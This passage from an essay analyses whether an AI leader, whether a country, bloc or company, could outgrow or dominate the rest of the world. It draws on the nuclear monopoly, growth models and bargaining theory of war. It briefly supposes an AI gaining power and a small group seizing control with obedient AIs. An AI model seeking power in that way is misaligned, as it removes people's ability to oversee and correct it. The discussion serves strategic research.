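Politics held the Americans back too. The mathematician John von Neumann called for a preventive war, but the public probably wouldn't have accepted killing millions of people without the excuse of self-defence. President Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and hoped at first for international control. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed that countries hand over the most dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Zaidi and Dafoe's view that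 this was a rare moment when influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly. The plan failed, and one lesson researchers draw is that rivals won't think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's advantage. The United States was willing to bargain over the technology itself for only a few years, and the countries reached no agreement in that time.

The American nuclear monopoly did bring some influence. Stalin dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan when Truman refused it. During the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, Soviet forces left the air routes open and eventually lifted the blockade rather than escalate. Avey attributes this caution partly to fear of the bomb, while admitting there is little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders were thinking. The bomb also led Stalin to order a crash programme to build one, so using the lead for influence helped to end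 it. The Soviet test surprised even people whose forecasts had been about right. A leader in AI might also misjudge how long it had left to use its advantage.

Anyone with enough computers can copy a finished AI almost at once, whereas nuclear weapons took years to mass-produce. A four-year lead in AI might therefore be usable much sooner than a four-year lead in nuclear weapons, at least for hacking or persuasion.

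### How often technology jumps

An abrupt lead might come from a sudden jump in what AI can do. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for such jumps in the history of other technologies. It measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. If a machine's performance had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that was a jump of 95 years, because the same gain would have taken 100 years at the previous rate.

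AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions from a Facebook question, a Quora question, a public bounty and its researchers' own searches. The researchers had no formal procedure for choosing among them and deliberately looked for cases that seemed abrupt. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its past trend. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one such jump. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, 32% is roughly an upper limit on how common they are in similar trends. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count of 50 technologies, reports big jumps in 12 and includes a guess that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 8% of the total.

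Many of the ten jumps had little strategic value. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, which lost money for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but it could not hit a target smaller than a city. Single features such as size jumped more often than measures of how well a product did its job. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, contained no jump of even ten years' progress, though both records end by 2018. Grace also found that jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump.

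These figures make a sudden jump in AI seem possible but not the most likely course. They are much weaker evidence about who would be ahead afterwards, because they compare a technology with its own past rather than with a rival's version. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power per unit of weight, but the United States was only four years ahead of the Soviet Union. The first intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1957, was about 500 years ahead of the previous trend in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic. The United States first launched its own, the Atlas, the same year.

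## Growth models: whether one country could outgrow the rest

A leading country could end up producing nearly everything in the world without attacking anyone, if its economy grew fast enough for long enough. Other countries would keep their borders and armies but only a tiny fraction of the wealth. Tom Davidson examined this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He called his conclusions tentative and did not address whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. He later agreed with Winter-Levy that he had overlooked nuclear deterrence. His argument is therefore mainly about who would end up with the resources, and much less about whether the leader could control a nuclear-armed country.

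### When bigger economies grow faster

Economies have lately grown at a roughly constant percentage rate. If two countries grow at the same rate, a head start does not turn into dominance by itself, because the ratio of their sizes stays the same. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and if both grew at 3% a year for a century, it would still be about eight times the size.

AI could change this by letting a country turn its output into workers. At present, a country that keeps building factories runs short of people to staff them. If AI and robots can do the work, extra output pays for extra robots, which produce still more. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, twice as many robots and factories would make twice as many goods, so if the larger population of AIs also finds any improvement in efficiency, output more than doubles. Each doubling then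 comes sooner than the last. Davidson used this formula for such growth:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the number of years elapsed, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate. Suppose a leader starts with an output of 60, a follower with 40, and k is 1/6000.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share |
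|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1% | 40 | 0.7% | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 2% | 60 | 1% | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 10% | 100 | 1.7% | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 100% | 118 | 2% | 98% |

The leader takes nothing from the follower, whose output almost triples. But the follower's share of world output falls from 40% to 2%, dropping only about 7 percentage points in the first 50 years and about 31 in the next 49.

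k and t appear in the formula only as the product kt. If k were 100 times larger, every share in the table would arrive 100 times sooner, and the leader would reach 86% in about eleven months instead of 90 years. The pace of growth therefore changes how long the follower has to copy the leader's technology and how long anyone has to negotiate, but not who outgrows whom, much as takeoff time cancelled out of the Lag-Attack-Defense model.

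The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 100, which physical limits on energy, materials and technology would prevent. The follower in this example is always fifty years behind, with an output of 60 in year 50 and 120 in year 100, so it can catch up once the leader stops growing. If both countries hit a limit at 6,000, the leader gets there in year 99 and the follower draws level in year 149. The leader produces more than 90% of world output for about 47 years. With k 100 times larger, that period lasts less than six months. Davidson likewise expected a lead in output to be temporary, unless the leader used it to take something lasting, such as resources in space.

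### Would growth speed up like this?

Most economists don't expect one country to outgrow the rest. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was that the US economy would grow about 2.5% a year. Even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected growth of only 3.5%. At that rate, if the rest of the world grew at 2.5%, the US share of world output would rise from 25% to about 35% in fifty years.

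One reason to expect so little is that the tasks machines still can't do may hold back the economy. Suppose an economy has two tasks, A and B, and its output is 1 ÷ (1/A + 1/B). If people complete 100 units of each, output is 50. If machines then raise A to ten million and B stays at 100, output rises only to just under 100. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links and fitted a much fuller model of this kind to US history. When they assumed that AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reached only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assumed that the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes became infinite, but not until around 2060, once machines had taken over the last weak links.

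Models that predict much faster growth generally assume those links away. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), standard growth models consistently predict growth about ten times faster than today's if AI can replace people at most or all tasks, though regulation could prevent it. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research might not. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) sets a less strict condition. In its model, growth explodes if the gains from research speeding up other research and from output funding more research together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors was enough.

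The two sides therefore agree more than their forecasts suggest. Nearly everyone who models complete automation gets explosive growth, but they disagree about how complete automation will be and how long the last tasks will take to automate. Karger and colleagues' respondents relied heavily on past growth rates and the slow adoption of earlier technologies, which are sensible guides to AI as a tool but poor ones if AI replaces the whole workforce. Still, the analysis that follows depends on a kind of growth that no country has ever had.

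### Trade and the need for a majority

Davidson first considered the objection that countries trade. If the United States has 25% of world output and everyone else trades freely, the rest of the world behaves like one economy with 75%. It then outgrows the United States, because a trading bloc's growth depends on its total size, not the size of its members. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can cut the others off without being outgrown. It could then also keep trading but insist on terms that preserve its advantage. Below half, its threat to stop trading would be weak, because it would be the one to shrink.

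Davidson thought that a leader in AI might well pass 50% of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1% to 8%. The ratio of US output to the rest of the world's is now about 1 to 3. If US output grew eightfold relative to the rest, the ratio would be 8 to 3, giving the US 73% of the total. The same calculation gives China two thirds.

This is a weak comparison. Britain's rise took four centuries, more than half of them before the Industrial Revolution, and it ended with Britain at 8%, far from a majority. A share of 1% is also much easier to multiply by eight than a share of 25%, which is why Davidson had to multiply the ratio instead. The better lesson from the period may be that industrial countries as a group pulled far ahead of the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI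 could cause a second divergence, after 25 years in which many poorer countries have grown faster than the richest ones.

An alliance could reach half of world output without any such rise. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5%, and would fall short without Canada's 2%. So a small member could demand a lot in return for staying, much as the Tlaxcalans could while Cortés still needed them. It should do so before the bloc has grown large enough to manage without it.

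### Nobody makes everything

The second objection is that no country could suddenly stop trading, because none is self-sufficient. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make such chips alone. Davidson imagined that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had 60% of world output before the break would still have 60% afterwards and would still be on course to outgrow the others. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten a break to get a better deal.

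His reply assumes that the leader and the rest of the world lose the same share of their output. If the leader's output fell to a third of its earlier level while everyone else's fell only to half, a 60–40 split would become 20–20, and the leader would lose its majority. A leader that depends on foreign suppliers for its chips might well lose a larger share than other countries.

Davidson's stronger point was that the faster growth is, the sooner a leading country could recover from abandoning its trading partners. At 3% growth, a country that lost two thirds of its output would need 37 years to recover, which no government would accept. If output doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months, and if it doubled every week, about 11 days. These figures are probably too low, because a smaller economy grows more slowly in Davidson's formula. Even so, a leader would lose much less by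 abandoning its partners during very rapid growth than in a gradual transition, when they are worth keeping.

### Copying the leader

The third objection, which Davidson found the most convincing, is that other countries could keep up with the leader through diffusion, the spread of technology by trade, copying, leaks or theft. They could start from existing products, published results or stolen files instead of making each discovery from scratch. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century because they could adopt existing technologies. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on training techniques from American firms.

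The size of this advantage depends on the distinction between calendar lag and catch-up time in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of two countries racing to develop AI. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. If a follower can copy in four months what the leader did in the past year, its calendar lag is a year and its catch-up time is four months. In the example with outputs of 60 and 40, the two are equal, at fifty years, because the follower copies nothing.

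Secrecy would be hard to enforce. Rivals can train their own AI on the answers of any model that a company sells access to, and they can take apart any robot or chip they can buy. Davidson also thought that American companies would have strong reasons to work abroad. AI provides thinking, which is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and physical labor, and most of those are outside the United States. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany.

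Each such sale enriches the firm that makes it but reduces the leading country's future share. To outgrow the world, a government would have to forbid many profitable deals. Davidson thought this most likely if a small group seized power in the leading country and used obedient AIs to run it, or if the United States and its allies extended their restrictions on chip exports to leave authoritarian countries behind. Otherwise, he expected competition between firms to spread the technology. That competition helps the 1% group because it keeps more than one country worth bargaining with.

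AI won't spread equally to every country. The Council of Economic Advisers cites estimates that the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025 but only 19% of the visits to ChatGPT, so use had spread much further than hardware. But the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which tracks the use of Anthropic's Claude models, found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its population, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. If heavy users gain most from AI, poorer countries could stop catching up. Germany or Singapore may stay close to the leading country while Nigeria falls far behind.

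### Would six months be enough?

Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about diffusion because he expected leaks and copying to continue at human speed. If AI made the leader's economy advance 100 times faster than normal, German engineers would still need months or years to understand a new product, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expected leaks to stop once AIs did the secret work, since a data centre full of AIs has no employees for a spy to recruit.

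Davidson asked why copying would speed up less than inventing, if a copier has all the clues that an inventor has and more. The two were imagining different followers. Davidson assumed that the Germans had powerful AI or could rent it, while Kokotajlo assumed that they had no access to it. Kokotajlo agreed that copying would speed up almost as much as invention if both sides had similar AI. Davidson agreed that six months could be a huge gap during a very fast improvement in AI software. He estimated that the leader would have roughly a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. He accepted that copying might well be too slow with a gap that large.

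Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about what would follow. Davidson expected the burst of software progress to run out, after which the follower would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories then took many more years, the follower would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expected the industrial expansion to start before the software burst ended, so by the time the follower caught up in software, the leader would already have more than half of the productive capacity that mattered. He thought that even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the world from a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. But when he imagined Israel with 5% of the world's computing power and the United States with more than ten times as much, he concluded that the United States would catch up.

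Davidson also doubted that the firms the leader needed would have to accept its terms. ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the second-placed developer instead. Kokotajlo answered that a leader with vastly superior AI could hack ASML, buy it, or outbid it for its suppliers. Davidson thought that bypassing ASML would still take many months, because the company had built its plants from many years' worth of its suppliers' output. A leader only six months ahead couldn't spare much time for that. Davidson considered Kokotajlo's strongest argument to be that the leader could sabotage its rivals and stay ahead for years, which would leave ASML with no other developer to wait for.

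### The winners might split again

The fourth objection is that outgrowing the rest sets a precedent, similar to Bostrom's example of the hundred people who could shut one another out. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of world output formed a trading bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, so anyone who foresees this has a reason not to form the first bloc.

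Davidson gave several reasons why the fear might not deter the bloc. People sometimes stage coups even though a coup makes the next one more likely. The members might use AI to make binding promises never to split. They might share an ideology, such as support for democracy, that would not justify a second split. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away. He found the last two reasons the most convincing.

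The reply about governments is sound, but it shows only that the country would stay united. Its government might still cut most citizens out of the gains once it no longer needed their work or taxes. Binding promises would be more useful to a minority. If a bloc's members had to guarantee one another's shares before any of them would join, the 1% group could ask for its share to be included in the same agreement.

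### Could one company do it?

Davidson thought it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow everyone else. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps gained by automating its own research first and then buying most of the world's AI chips. That would give it nearly all the world's capacity for mental work. It would still have to get factories, machines and robots before a rival caught up.

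The world's stock of such physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. A company would have to start with a small stock of machines that build more machines. In Davidson's example, the company begins with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months to grow it. If the stock doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion, more than everyone else has. If it doubles once a year, which was his estimate for the period just after AI matches people, it reaches only about $1.7 trillion.

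After his exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson decided that he should have started counting later, when the burst of software progress was ending and AI could design much better robots. That made the company's success more plausible, though he would still have bet against it. His most promising case had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of starting capital and a doubling time that began at about a month and kept getting shorter. If the doubling time stayed at a month, the company would finish with $16 trillion, or 4% of the world's present capital stock. To match the whole stock, it would need to double its capital every 17 days on average. It might succeed with less capital than that, because new robots could be much more useful for further growth than old office buildings of the same value.

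A company is better coordinated than a country, so it could more easily refuse deals that helped its rivals. But its government would have strong security reasons to intervene as soon as it saw the company building industrial power on this scale. A plan that took six months would depend on officials not intervening during that time.

### Software, chips and factories

Whether power ends up with a company, a country or many countries depends partly on which kinds of work AI has to take over before progress speeds up. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that AI drives by improving the means of making better AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three types in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

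| Kind of explosion | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Who has power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training new models (about three months) | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms |
| AI technology | AI research and chip design | Printing enough new chips (many months) | About 75% | The same owners, plus the firms that supply chips |
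| Full stack | All of this, plus building and running chip factories | Building the factories (years) | About 90% | All of these, plus much of mining, energy and construction |

The percentages are rough guesses that ignore regulation and war. Progress accelerates if doubling the effort put into AI more than doubles the output. This becomes more likely with each further kind of work that AI takes over.

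A software explosion concentrates power because the leader can carry it out with what it already has. It requires no new chips, so the leader doesn't depend on Taiwan to make them or on the Netherlands to supply the machines. Whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms can go fastest, and Davidson and colleagues think that one country or even one company might pull very far ahead. If this happens, they expect it to happen in the United States. An explosion that depends on better chips would let Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands withhold supplies the leader needs. A full-stack explosion also requires mines, power stations and builders, which are spread over many countries, and it takes long enough for those who control these resources to realize how much the leader depends on them.

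The three could also come one after another. In what Davidson and colleagues call the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and further progress has to wait for chips and factories. That would give followers the pause that Davidson expected in his argument with Kokotajlo. In their rapid scenario, which is close to Kokotajlo's view, software improves at least a millionfold within months and makes new chips and factories much quicker to build, so industry takes off before software has noticeably slowed. The pause between software and industry could matter more to the 1% group than the speed of either, since a leader waiting for factories that others own has a reason to offer the owners something.

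A full-stack explosion would spread power among the owners of industry, who are not necessarily friendly to minorities. Davidson and colleagues think it could favour China and the Gulf states, which can build quickly and face fewer rules, and that authoritarian countries might generally do better in it than democracies. The 1% group would then have more governments to approach and more time to do so, but some of those governments would not be used to listening to groups like it.

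## Bargaining models: when rivals still gain from agreeing to share

A leader may offer to share future resources because it needs factories or chips that others own, or because it isn't certain to stay ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) analyses deals that rivals could make before they know who will win. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most work about as well as people can.) In its main example, the United States and China both expect one of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage unless they make a deal first, and they agree on how likely each is to win.

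### The least each side would accept

Each country starts with 10 units of resources. If they compete, the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If they make a deal, they divide the 10,000 between them. Both value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase adds 1 to the value they get. A single unit has a value of 0, 100 units have a value of 2, and 10,000 units have a value of 4.

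Let p be the chance that the United States wins. Competing then gives it an average value of

p × 4 + (1 − p) × 0 = 4p

A guaranteed 10^(4p) units would have the same value, so that is the least the United States would accept in place of a contest. China wins with probability 1 − p, so the least it would accept is 10^(4(1 − p)). The bargaining surplus is what is left of the resources after each side has received this minimum:

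S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Chance that the US wins | US minimum | China's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At even odds, each side would accept as little as 1% of the total to avoid an even chance of ending up with almost nothing. Both would accept an even split as long as p is between about 8% and 92%. If p is 99%, the United States would insist on about 91% of the total, but China could still bargain for up to 9%, far more than the 1% group hopes for.

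*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* made the same point more simply, saying that a guaranteed 20% of future resources is worth more than a 20% chance of getting them all. In the logarithmic model, a side with a 20% chance of winning would accept a guaranteed share of about 6 units, far less than the 2,000 units that make up 20% of the total.

The two sides don't have to agree exactly about the odds. If both were 90% sure of winning, they would each need at least 3,981 units, or 7,962 together, and could still make a deal. If both were 95% sure, they would need 12,619 together, and no deal would be possible. The result also doesn't depend much on the loser keeping so little. If nuclear weapons let the loser keep its original 10 units, the surplus at even odds is still about 9,370.

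A surplus this large could also support other people's aims. If the two powers split the resources evenly and each gave 50 of its 5,000 units to the 1% group, each would lose only about 0.1% of the value it places on its share. The powers would still need some reason to give these units away.

### Why waiting has a cost

The surplus tends to shrink as a contest goes on, because the odds usually move away from even as both sides learn who is ahead. But the odds can also move back toward even, so waiting doesn't obviously reduce the surplus on average.

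Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, which gives a surplus of 8,409, and next year's news will move that chance to either 70% or 90%. The two must be equally likely, because if both sides expected the news to favour the United States, they would already have raised their estimate above 80%. (Statisticians call such an estimate a martingale.) At 70%, the surplus would rise to 9,353, and at 90% it would fall to 6,016. The average of these is 7,685, about 720 less than today's surplus. The average falls wherever the chance starts, as long as it is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount, because the graph of S(p) is an arch.

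The favoured side may still want to wait. Suppose the two always divide the surplus equally. At 80%, the United States would get 5,789 units and China 4,211. If they waited, the United States would get either 5,308 or 6,989, which it values as much as a guaranteed 6,091. China would get 4,692 or 3,011, which it values as much as a guaranteed 3,759. So waiting helps the United States and hurts China. But the two guaranteed amounts add up to about 9,850, less than the 10,000 units they could divide today. China could therefore offer the United States 6,150 units now, and both would do better than if they waited. Forethought concludes that two rational powers should always want to settle as early as they can, whatever the odds.

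The surplus is smaller at 95% odds, but a deal still divides the same 10,000 units. The most that China could get is about 3,690 units, compared with 9,900 at even odds, so delay mainly hurts whichever side turns out to be behind.

### Small steps and large ones

Forethought's model shows that waiting loses value on average. The model doesn't include calendar time, so the loss from a month's delay depends on how far the odds move in that month.

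Suppose the odds are even and the surplus is 9,800. In an abrupt transition, a single breakthrough might move the United States' chance straight to 95% or 5%, and either change would cut the surplus to 3,688. In a gradual transition, a year's developments might move it only to 60% or 40%, leaving a surplus of 9,709. If the same side then had two more good years, the surplus would fall to 9,353 and then 8,409. Governments that failed to agree in the first year could try again in each of the next three, with at least 85% of the original surplus still available.

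If the odds move by 10 percentage points at a time, equally likely up or down, they take 16 steps on average to get from 50–50 to 90–10. Both sides would still accept an even split at that point. That gives them about 16 years to negotiate at one step a year, but about 16 days at one step a day. Governments failed to agree on international control of nuclear weapons during the four years of the American monopoly, so 16 days would be of little use unless the two sides had nearly finished negotiating beforehand.

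However, the speed of AI progress is different from the size of the steps. If two countries stayed level through six months of extremely fast progress, the odds would stay near even and almost the whole surplus would last throughout. A gradual transition could still include one very large step, such as a discovery that made every submarine visible. The argument that a gradual transition offers many windows therefore depends on the odds changing gradually too.

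### If twice as much is twice as good

The surplus in this model comes entirely from both sides' dislike of risk. If they instead valued resources linearly, so that 10,000 units were worth twice as much as 5,000, the United States would accept no less than 10,000p + (1 − p), and China no less than 10,000(1 − p) + p. These minimums add up to 10,001 whatever the odds, one unit more than there is to divide, so no division would satisfy both sides.

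Whether powers care about risk in this way depends on what they want resources for. A government that wants its citizens to be safe and comfortable could achieve nearly all of that with a small fraction of the total. The 1% group wants as many happy lives as possible, so it could do twice as much with twice as many galaxies. Most governments today are probably closer to the logarithmic case, but an ideological movement or an AI that gained power might not be.

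A deal is possible even if only one side is cautious. If China values resources logarithmically but the United States does not, China would still accept 100 units at even odds, while the United States would want about 5,000. That leaves about 4,900 units to bargain over, although the United States would get at least half of everything.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that because war is destructive, there should nearly always be some agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting. If a war destroyed 20% of 10,000 units of resources, the winner would get 8,000. Two sides with linear values would then need only 8,001 units between them to prefer a settlement, leaving 1,999 to share. This surplus is the same whether the stronger side has a 99% or a 50% chance of winning, provided the weaker side can still do as much damage. Powers with linear values therefore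 have less reason to hurry to settle. The follower's bargaining position depends on whether it can still do serious damage in a war.

### Trades between smaller parties

Groups that mind risk less than others can profit by insuring them. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who think a rich future and a poor one equally likely. Each will have 100 units of resources in the rich future and 10 in the poor one. Annie values resources linearly and Bob logarithmically. They agree that Bob will give Annie 30 units if the future is rich, and Annie will give Bob 8 if it is poor. Annie's average rises from 55 units to 66, while Bob's prospects improve from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to a guaranteed 35.5. If the 1% group sold insurance like this to many people, it would own more than its original share in the futures with the most to divide.

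A group could also move its resources towards the futures in which it thinks they would do most good. Forethought imagines that Ava sees a 10% chance that a moral theory like the 1% group's is correct, in which case each unit of resources would do 100 times as much good. She agrees with people who don't share her concern that she will pay them if the theory turns out to be wrong and they will pay her if it turns out to be right. A trusted AI might judge which is the case. If there are enough people to trade with, she can increase the good she expects to do about ninefold. The increase could never be more than tenfold, however much good the resources would do if the theory were right, because she can at best stake everything she has on a one-in-ten chance. With only one equally wealthy partner, she could at most double the good she expects to do.

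These trades may be hard to enforce. If governments auction the rights to other stars, people can stake money they already have. But if governments give every citizen an equal claim to the stars, most future wealth will arrive as a windfall, and courts in common-law countries generally don't enforce promises to hand over income from a contract that doesn't yet exist. If nobody can own or sell such resources, people could still trade political support.

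People might also sell their claims far too cheaply. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. As one safeguard, Forethought suggests limiting how much of their eventual claim people can stake, perhaps to 10%. People with nothing to trade would need some other way to get a share.

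### Promises that the winner has no reason to keep

All the gains from making a deal early depend on the winner keeping its word. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, which summarizes the same research, objected that powerful parties have often broken their earlier deals.

Fearon explained how this problem can lead to war even when both sides know that a better deal exists. A state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to demand more later. Its declining rival may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Even if the rival doesn't fear invasion, the peace it would have to accept in a few years may be bad enough to make it attack.

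Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that bargaining breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which in this case is what the two sides save by not fighting.

Suppose a leader and a follower divide resources worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20 of them. The follower now has an even chance of winning, so it can expect 40 a year from fighting. If it waits, the leader's chance of winning will rise to 95% next year. The leader could then expect 76 a year from a war and would not settle for less, so the follower would get at most 24. The leader can offer the follower all 100 this year, but it cannot credibly promise more than 24 a year after that. A follower that cares enough about the long run will attack now. If the leader's chance rose only to 60%, the leader would insist on 48 a year, and the follower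 could keep 52 without fighting.

For very patient states, this sort of one-off shift leads to war if it is larger than

d ÷ (1 − d)

where d is the fraction of the resources that a war destroys. When d is 20%, the limit is 25 percentage points. The jump from 50% to 95% is far above this limit, and the step from 50% to 60% is well below it. If a war destroyed at least half of everything, no shift would be large enough to justify it. Nuclear weapons might therefore seem to remove the danger. But d is a fraction of all the resources at stake, including future ones, and a war that ruined many cities might destroy only a small part of what the winner could eventually use.

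Small steps do less to prevent war if they all favor the leader. A very patient follower that foresees ten such steps, with the leader at 95% by the end, has much the same reason to attack before the first as it would before one large step. A long decline does at least give the leader more years to compensate the follower.

The follower may also lose its share without a war. Powell describes another of Fearon's models, in which each piece of territory that a state gains makes it stronger. If its strength rises smoothly, the two states never fight, because the growing state makes a series of demands, each just small enough that its rival prefers to give in. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a jump in strength. A gradual AI transition could similarly stay peaceful while the follower's share shrinks every year.

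Fearon's example of a promise that nobody could have believed comes from the First World War. German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing military power and what Russia would do with it in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thought such a deal so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He added that this fear probably didn't cause the war by itself, though it made Germany more willing to risk one. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that economic shifts large and fast enough to cause preventive wars have been extremely rare. An abrupt AI transition could produce a much larger shift than any government has faced.

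*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It estimates a better than even chance that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which nobody could hold that country to earlier treaties. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that any realistic commitment is unlikely to matter enough when a state's survival is at stake.

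Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, looked for ways the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use such an advantage to destroy them as independent states. Simply spending money to show goodwill doesn't work, because an aggressive government has even more to gain from its rivals' trust than a peaceful one does. A good reputation is worth less to a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Even a sincere government may lose office, or change its mind once it has the power.

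Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to get it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it aggressively. The overall risk is 12.5%, so modest reassurance might be enough to keep the rival from attacking. A rival that expects to catch up also needs a promise of restraint to last only until it does, so such promises should be easier to believe when the transition is gradual.

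Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss the prospect of a decisive advantage as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. But these policymakers also have little reason to negotiate over how to share the results, and by the time they take the prospect seriously, the odds may no longer be close to even.

### Groups whose power will soon pass

A group that expects to lose its bargaining power should ask for something that will still protect it afterwards. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this idea to explain why rich elites gave poorer people the vote in the nineteenth century. Britain extended the vote in stages, in 1832, 1867 and 1884.

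In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite starts with all the political power, and the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years. In those years, the elite can tax itself and give the money to the poor. Once the threat has passed, the elite has no reason to continue, and the poor know this. If threats are rare, temporary payments aren't enough to prevent a revolution, so the elite extends the vote. The poor, who are the majority, can then set taxes every year, even when they can't threaten a revolution. If threats are frequent, the poor can count on frequent payments, and the elite keeps its monopoly on power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state instead of extending the vote.

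They later corrected the proposition on when each outcome occurs, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) records, so the general logic is more useful than the exact threshold. Some evidence also suggests that fear of unrest mattered. Aidt et al. (2015) studied the British election of 1831, held soon after the Swing riots by farm workers. They found that voters who had experienced the riots at first hand became more likely to support politicians who favoured reform.

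If the 1% group has influence for only a few months before an abrupt transition, it should ask for a constitutional right to its share, or a veto over changes to the agreement, rather than a grant of money. An ordinary vote would not protect the group as it protected the poor, who could outvote the rich.

A gradual transition could lead the group to accept a worse deal. If it had influence year after year, it might accept a series of payments, as the poor do in the model when threats are frequent. If its influence then ended suddenly, it would have no lasting claim to anything. Even a constitutional right might not be safe. Acemoglu and Robinson assume the elite cannot take back the vote, but a leader with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to cancel any right it had granted.

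### Growing in matched steps

To address the problem of broken promises, Forethought first suggests replacing one enormous promise with many small ones. The two powers agree to grow at the same rate and watch each other. Growing from 10 units of resources each to 5,000 would take about nine doublings. If one grew faster than agreed, the other would retaliate while the difference was still small.

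This works only if each side can see what the other has, no single breach can decide the contest, and both care enough about the future. Suppose cooperation is worth 100 a year to each side. A side that cheats gets 150 this year, but cooperation then ends and it gets 40 a year from then on. Cheating gains it 50 once and loses it 60 in every later year, so cheating is a bad idea unless it cares very little about the future. But if cheating would win the whole contest, no one could punish it afterwards. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but who would each like to shoot the other in the back.

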